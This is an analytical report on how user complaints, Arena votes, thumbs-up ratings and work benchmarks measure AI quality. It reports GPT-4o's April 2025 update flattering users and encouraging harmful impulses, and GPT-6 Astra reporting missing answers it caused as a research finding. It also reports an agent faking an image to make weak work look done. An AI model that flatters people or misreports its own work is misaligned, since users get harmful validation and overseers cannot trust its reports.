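Two of the five waves of complaints were clearly right, one was partly right, one remains unresolved and one was probably a false alarm. Users were mostly not to blame for the long delays. In March 2026, they began complaining soon after the first change, but the postmortem came about seven weeks later, according to a technology executive quoted by LeadDev. Vague complaints are slow to act on because engineers can't tell from them which of many changes is responsible. Anthropic credited the people who had sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that it could reproduce. OpenAI improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact machine that produced it.

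Complaints also don't reveal every fault. The limit on wordiness lasted only four days, and Anthropic found it through wider testing, although earlier complaints had prompted that testing.

The number of false alarms is unknown. Some people are always complaining, so almost any fault will follow a complaint. Companies have little reason to investigate small waves of complaints, or to publish a report when they find nothing. Even then, they may have missed a fault, as the Codex case shows.

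Suppose a product is faulty in five of 50 weeks, and users complain loudly in all five. If they also complain loudly in five of the other 45 weeks, half of the waves of complaints are false alarms. If they do so in 20 of those weeks, four-fifths are. If the company publishes a report only when it finds a fault, outsiders see the same five confirmed cases either way. They can tell from the reports that complaints are worth investigating, but not how likely the next wave is to reflect a real fault.

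These sources can be judged by whether the provider later found a fault that made its product worse. By that measure, users were right in August 2025 and March 2026, when they complained of a decline and Anthropic's evaluations showed little or no sign of one. Laurenzo's logs documented a change more precisely than any other source, but Laurenzo's explanation of its cause was largely unsupported, and the postmortem doesn't explain much of what the logs recorded. In 2023, it was unclear whether the complaints or OpenAI's denial was more accurate, because tests showed that GPT-4 had changed but not whether it had become worse for most users.

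## User votes and ratings: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Complaints come only from users who choose to make them. A company can partly avoid that problem by asking many users for quick judgments and counting them all. The website Chatbot Arena asks users to vote for the better of two answers, and OpenAI collects clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In April 2025, a model that soon fell out of favor did well on both kinds of count.

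### From votes to ratings

The research organization LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The company that runs it today was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote.

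The site's ratings use the scale of chess ratings. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site, used the Elo system from chess. Chiang and colleagues replaced it with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the chance that a voter who picks a winner picks A is

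P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1300 points and B has 1200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. P is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%.

| Lead in points | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 17 | 52% |
| 38 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' ratings, and these differences can be added together. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the rating system predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

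Ratings have sampling error, as benchmark scores do. After 1,000 votes against equally rated opponents, a model's rating has a 95% interval of about ±22 points, and many models' ratings differ by less than that.

Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But the rating measures which of two answers people prefer after reading them, not whether the answer is correct or how much it helps anyone.

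### Second place and 32nd place

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement gave an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison noted that Maverick was in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added a correction that the second-place model was not the one Meta had released.

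LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. According to Surge AI, a competitor of LMArena, the tuned model responded to a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer it.

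LMArena then tested the version of Meta's Maverick that people could download. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place on 11 April. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all older models.

Maverick did less well on benchmarks than the tuned version's rating suggested. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the model as 15th of 101 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its release and 160th of 248 now. The index and Chatbot Arena cover different models, so 15th on one is not directly comparable with 32nd on the other, but both are well below the tuned version's second place.

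The votes accurately reflected what voters liked. The mistake was using one model's rating to advertise another, which LMArena's rules at the time did not prevent.

### Private tests

Meta had tested many models on the site before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 anonymous models from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Companies saw the scores from these private tests and could release the best-scoring version, while the other scores stayed secret. Many of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

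Publishing only the best of many scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, each gets 1,000 votes, and the company publishes the highest rating. Each rating will typically be off by about 11 points, and the highest will be about 22 points too high.

In a small test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers between them. That gap is only about one standard error, about the size luck would produce. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

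The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and in one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another about 50 points from testing 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ from one another, and that the researchers chose this arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so 11 is a plausible figure for the part that comes from luck.

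LMArena is also right that this part disappears once enough new votes arrive after the release. But a version that voters actually prefer keeps its advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the site helps companies find their best models. It is a benefit only if voters prefer the better version, and the tuned Maverick is a reason to doubt that they do. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response skipped this point. In his view, letting companies test dozens of models and hide all but the best score encourages them to game the site and deprives the public of useful information.

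### Unequal data

Companies also receive the requests that visitors send to their models and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of comparisons in a single day, while one from the start-up Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%.

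LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the comparisons, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company could test as many private models as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could run them.

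Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help by training copies of a model on different mixtures of examples. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks, so it had mostly learned to do well with this kind of request and judge. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and that another AI model, not people, judges the answers. ArenaHard's results correlate strongly with Arena's (98.6%), but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that training on the data can raise a score without much general improvement, but it did not measure how much a real Arena rating would rise.

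### Length, tone and accuracy

Arena's staff had already looked for a bias toward style. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS asked why Claude ranked so low when "anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". It added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model as separate influences on each vote. It measured length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short than when they are long.

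Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient about eight times the next largest, for bulleted or numbered lists. The table shows how some models' ranks changed (several were tied for sixth).

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank after adjusting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The adjustment moved the rankings toward what Claude's users had been saying. However, it may overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more accurate.

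Tone also seems to affect votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a model classify the tone of answers on the site. Before any adjustment for length, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the adjustment, tone had a much smaller effect than length. The tuned Maverick fell in the adjusted rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

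Surge AI argues that voters choose impressive answers over correct ones. Its own reviewers disagreed with 52% of 500 votes. If voters and reviewers always picked a winner, random voting would lead to disagreement about half the time, so these votes would be almost worthless. It is hard to believe that this is true of the whole site, because random votes could not produce stable leads of 100 points or more. But voters can be consistent and still miss factual errors.

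In July 2026, Arena tested whether higher-rated models are more accurate. It extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from answers on its text and search leaderboards, and had AI agents check them on the web. About 87% of the claims in the text answers were true, and an answer contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. The correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy was positive but weak, and most of the top-rated models lost points when Arena took accuracy into account. OpenAI's models generally rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. A voter may well prefer an answer with nine true claims and one false one to an answer with three true claims, because it has more detail, and can't easily tell which claim is false.

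### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private tests | Only the company sees them |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed number |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
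| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| Publish a list of retired models | Done |

Arena has also made it harder to repeat the Maverick episode. A company that wants a rating on release day must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the rating if the two differ. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the rating of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The new votes address the luck in choosing the best of many scores, but they don't stop companies from tuning their models to voters' tastes.

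Arena has relied on adjusting the ratings to address that problem. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style adjustment as the default view of the text leaderboard, which Gemini 4 Carbon led on 28 October 2026. The accuracy adjustment is optional and gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. It now corrects for both biases.

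Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents by what happens in their sessions, such as errors, retries and corrections from users, rather than by votes for a winner. One measure recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. This gave agents that made more mistakes more chances to score well, and gave no credit to an agent that made none. Arena replaced the measure in September.

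### Rising standards

The votes are also evidence about the complaints that GPT-4 and Claude had become worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that often appeared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share did not change during 2024, when most of the voting took place.

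A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a voter would score one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 7. If they accept anything above 5, they vote for the second. If they have come to expect an 8 after using better models, they vote that both are bad. They score the second answer higher in both cases.

The increase appeared even when the researchers followed the same voters over time, although they could identify voters only by internet address. It also held after they allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests. They didn't have the text of the requests, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the records don't show. But if standards did rise, a model that stays the same will attract more and more complaints, as some people suspected in 2023. Rising standards don't explain the complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 that led Anthropic to find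 real faults.

A company can't easily compare this year's thumbs-down rate with last year's, because users rate each answer against their own standards, and those standards change. Asking users to vote between two answers avoids this problem, but both methods reward answers that please the user.

### An update that flattered people

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them.

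By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations within a few days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained how the fault arose and why nobody had stopped it.

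### How thumbs-up clicks entered training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, and a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

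Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the signal from users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
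|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If two changes each moved a quarter of the weight to users' ratings, both would pass if OpenAI tested them separately, because the candid answer would still score higher. If both went into the same update, training would favor the flattering answer. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combination may have tipped the model toward flattery.

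### Good numbers and a few doubts

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff then talk to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". After that, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which are randomized trials that give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings and behavior with those of other users.

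OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and A/B tests seemed to show that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the good results. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were not fully independent of training, because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had been used to train the model. A model that learns to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. Because users were randomly assigned, the difference in ratings could be attributed to the new version, but higher ratings did not necessarily mean that users benefited more.

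Average ratings can also hide rare harms, which a small test will probably miss. If one user in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer each week, that is about 5,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and some would publish the answer. Public complaints could therefore reveal within days a problem that a controlled experiment had missed.

The testers' doubts were vague. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also hasn't said how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. As with users' complaints, nobody can say how likely such a warning is to be right without counting the false alarms. But even a warning too unreliable to justify cancelling an update can justify a closer look. If OpenAI had spent a few more days asking the testers what felt off, somebody might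 have thought to test for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is an impression and the A/B tests look good. It promised to give interactive testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using people's feedback.

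These changes address most of what went wrong. OpenAI still has the harder job of deciding which impressions to act on, and it doesn't explain in either of its two accounts how it will do that.

The fair test of Maverick's first rating is how the version that people could download did with the same voters. The tuned version ranked second, but the downloadable version eventually ranked 32nd. Benchmark scores came closer to that result, placing the downloadable version 15th of 101. For the GPT-4o update, the fair test is whether OpenAI kept it. Offline evaluations and A/B tests both supported the release, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The few testers who felt that something was off judged it more accurately, although they had not identified the fault.

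## High scores and unaccepted work: paid projects and health advice

Voters on Chatbot Arena can prefer a wrong answer because they rarely check it. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by grading against an answer key or an automated test. But work that passes a test may still be useless to the person who asked for it. Researchers have checked how often this happens with software, freelance projects and medical advice.

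### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model receives the code from before the issue was fixed and writes a patch, which the benchmark checks with automatic tests.

In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in its first developer trial. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on about 38% of them, but METR's staff judged that none of it was ready to merge. They estimated that each passing solution needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task. A developer who immediately knew which solutions had passed would therefore have saved only about a quarter of the total time (0.38 × 2/3), minus the time spent on instructions and checking.

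That test covered one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger test. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote for 95 SWE-bench issues. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They did not know which patches came from AI.

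The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections must reflect taste or changed standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These two gaps imply the following averages.

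| Measure | Average across five models |
|---|---|
| Passes the automatic tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge it, adjusted | 33% |
| Maintainers would merge it, unadjusted | 23% |

Neither merge rate is exact. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and may have recognized some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made AI patches easier to accept.

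Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The merge rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write a test to check one specific change, so it may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and would have merged a patch for only one issue.

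METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap may be different now.

The gap helps explain why AI slowed down the developers in METR's first trial even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, suggests that code may have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers can accept it without careful checking. Becker also explains why success on one task may not save any work. If AI can do the first half of a job but not the second, and the second half requires knowing how the first was done, the developer has to study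 the AI's work before continuing and might as well have done both halves.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks of paid work gave very different impressions of the same models. GDPval, which OpenAI published in autumn 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's finished work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its new model GPT-5.2.

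GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in October 2025. The index consists of 240 freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects for which reviewers decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) also reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent of the time.

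Both benchmarks count a tie as a success, so ties can't explain the difference. The kind of work probably explains much of it. GDPval consists largely of files such as documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects include animation, architecture, 3D models and audio. Agents often failed at the basics of the freelance projects. According to Scale Labs, 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and some had more than one fault. The few early successes included reports, data retrieval, logos and sound effects.

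Project length is a less likely explanation, although the freelance projects took people longer on average. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, which does not hold for these projects.

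The amount of context a task provides also matters. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts detailed, self-contained tasks that need little background knowledge with the vaguer briefs that clients write for freelancers. An expert who writes a benchmark task has to spell out what a colleague would already know, which is part of the work. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reviews both benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect progress on the benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

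The choice of occupations also affects the average. GDPval's occupations were chosen for their economic weight. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI's effects vary so much across the economy. Their benchmark covers fields where they think the strongest models matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Neither choice is wrong, but an architect or an accountant can learn little about their own work from a single average.

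### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best automation rate rose quickly in 2026. Import AI (2026) reports a rate of 16.1% in July, for Claude Fable 5. It covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, or about 38 projects in 240. This result predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may well do better.

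| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the leader at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Both the models and the harness improved, and both contributed to the increase. Agents in 2025 had a budget of $30 per project. The last three in the table had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Nobody has published results for the older models in the new harness, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

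A completed project does not necessarily save the client money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), compared with an average freelance price of $633. Most attempts cost less than $150, but the client would also have to work out which results were acceptable.

Reviewing is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its average for four earlier models matched the reviewers' 3.3%, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, which is 2.9 and 2.3 times the reviewers' rates. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude.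 A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and AI judges are still bad at that.

Scale Labs reports that the human reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project was failing when it published that figure. Two reviewers who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree on 94% of them, so high agreement doesn't show that reviewers would pick the same few successes. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page in its collection of benchmark reviews, says there is not enough information to rate the benchmark.

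It is also unclear how the scores relate to the freelance market. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported research with Upwork, the source of the projects. The research found that demand for freelance work was shifting, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. These findings are consistent with AI changing what clients pay people to do without yet replacing most of those people, but they can't confirm an automation rate of 15.8%.

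### Six models with a new employee's instructions

Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work. One of its researchers made an early attempt, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and the AI failed every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger version from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt per task with no human help.

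In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that staff would have to meet. All of the work would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

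The scoring rule makes a large difference here. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. The table shows how often its work on the whole task would be acceptable.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A score of 65% on one scale can therefore be about 1% on another. In practice, a model that meets one requirement is more likely to meet the next, so the true chance of a perfect result would be higher than in the table. But the table still shows how a fairly small gain in average quality could take a model from useless to usually acceptable. Fable 5.1 could already usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from its test and now partly automates it. Removing such tasks keeps the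 test hard, but the average then leaves out work that AI already does well.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Enthusiastic users were testing the same models. In the same month, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. When he asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, it made a video without further help, and he thought the result was close to a human expert's work. The model could choose a project that suited it, while Epoch's staff needed a particular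 chart in a particular style. Mollick also said the model was well behind people in important areas, so his account is compatible with Epoch's result.

### When a test runs out of room

Some benchmarks can no longer measure progress because the best models solve nearly everything in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). OpenAI says these scores are at the limit of what the tests can measure. A few weeks later, the same model met 65% of Epoch's requirements.

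Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, treated the two kinds of test differently when it had early access to GPT-6 Astra. Its writers said they weren't qualified to discuss the scientific benchmarks, and instead tried the model on every practical task they could think of. After heavy use, some 20 billion tokens, they concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. This is one team's judgment of work the team chose.

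A model that solves all 100 tasks in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, by the rule for repeated attempts given earlier. At that rate, it would fail a job that requires 20 such steps in a row 46% of the time. A longer test could detect this failure rate, but only if its tasks resembled the steps of the job.

### Medical advice with and without a person in between

Epoch's models worked alone, while most people who ask a chatbot about their health have to describe the problem and interpret the answer themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that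 might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using chatbots | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No worse than chatbot users |

People with chatbots were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without them. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which didn't have chatbots.

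In the transcripts, some users left out important symptoms, and in other conversations the chatbot misunderstood or gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but only about half as many participants included one in their final answer.

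Today's models are much stronger than these three, which all date from 2024, but a better model would solve only part of the problem. If it mentioned the right condition in every conversation and people still picked it up half of the time, they would name a relevant condition in 50% of cases, barely more than the control group's 47%. To do much better, a model would also have to ask for missing symptoms and make the important answer hard to overlook. Newer models may do both, but higher scores on written medical questions are not evidence that they do. Bean and colleagues also used other AI models as simulated patients, which did better than the real participants and did not reliably show where people would have trouble.

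The trial is also limited because its participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can convey and has more reason to ask follow-up questions.

Trained users can do better with the same generation of model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which partnered with OpenAI on the study. A tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. The tool read the notes directly, so nobody had to decide what to ask it, and the clinicians could judge its warnings.

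### What stories of chatbot diagnoses add

In September 2023, the news site Today reported that a boy had seen 17 doctors in three years about chronic pain. His mother entered his MRI notes into ChatGPT line by line, and it suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition of the spine. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis, so the case is strong evidence that a chatbot can suggest a diagnosis that doctors have missed.

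The story also resembles the first row of the table more than the second, because the mother gave the chatbot nearly everything in the file, as Bean and colleagues did when they tested chatbots alone. Such accounts are useful for showing what a determined user can achieve, and so which habits might be worth teaching, but they don't show how often users succeed. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. If only one in a million of them each day received a correct diagnosis that doctors had missed, there would be about 15,000 such cases a year, enough for a steady supply of news stories.

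Stories of harm also don't show how common the harmful advice is. In 2025, a journal of the American College of Physicians published the case of a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He was admitted to hospital with bromide poisoning. His doctors did not have a record of his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The case does identify a specific danger that developers can test for.

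This section judges these sources by whether the people who needed the work could use it. SWE-bench scores implied that models could solve about 58% of issues, but maintainers would have merged the patches for a third or fewer. GDPval's 70.9% suggested that AI was already as good as professionals at many paid tasks, while the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% suggested that it could finish almost no projects. The Remote Labor Index was more accurate for whole commissions, judging by reviewers' opinions of what a client would accept, and Epoch's staff tasks support its result. Mollick's "almost" was a better guide to Fable 5.2 than the model's place at the top of a capability index. In health, the chatbots' performance on their own greatly overstated what the public would achieve with them, and published diagnoses showed what was possible but not what was usual.

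Benchmarks were better at tracking the direction of progress and the ranking of models. Test scores and merge rates both rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although merge rates may have risen more slowly. The AI judge that overstated every new model's automation rate still ranked the models almost correctly. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on both Epoch's index and Epoch's staff tasks.

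## Mathematicians' reports and the proofs of 2026

Readers usually cannot check an anecdote about AI, but mathematical claims are an exception. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, whoever wrote it and however many attempts failed first, and computers can now check many proofs too. Between October 2025 and November 2026, people repeatedly claimed that AI had solved open mathematical problems, and outsiders could check most of these claims.

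### Ten problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand questions, scattered across his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In the autumn of 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT and learned from the reply that somebody had already published a solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others, according to Scientific American.

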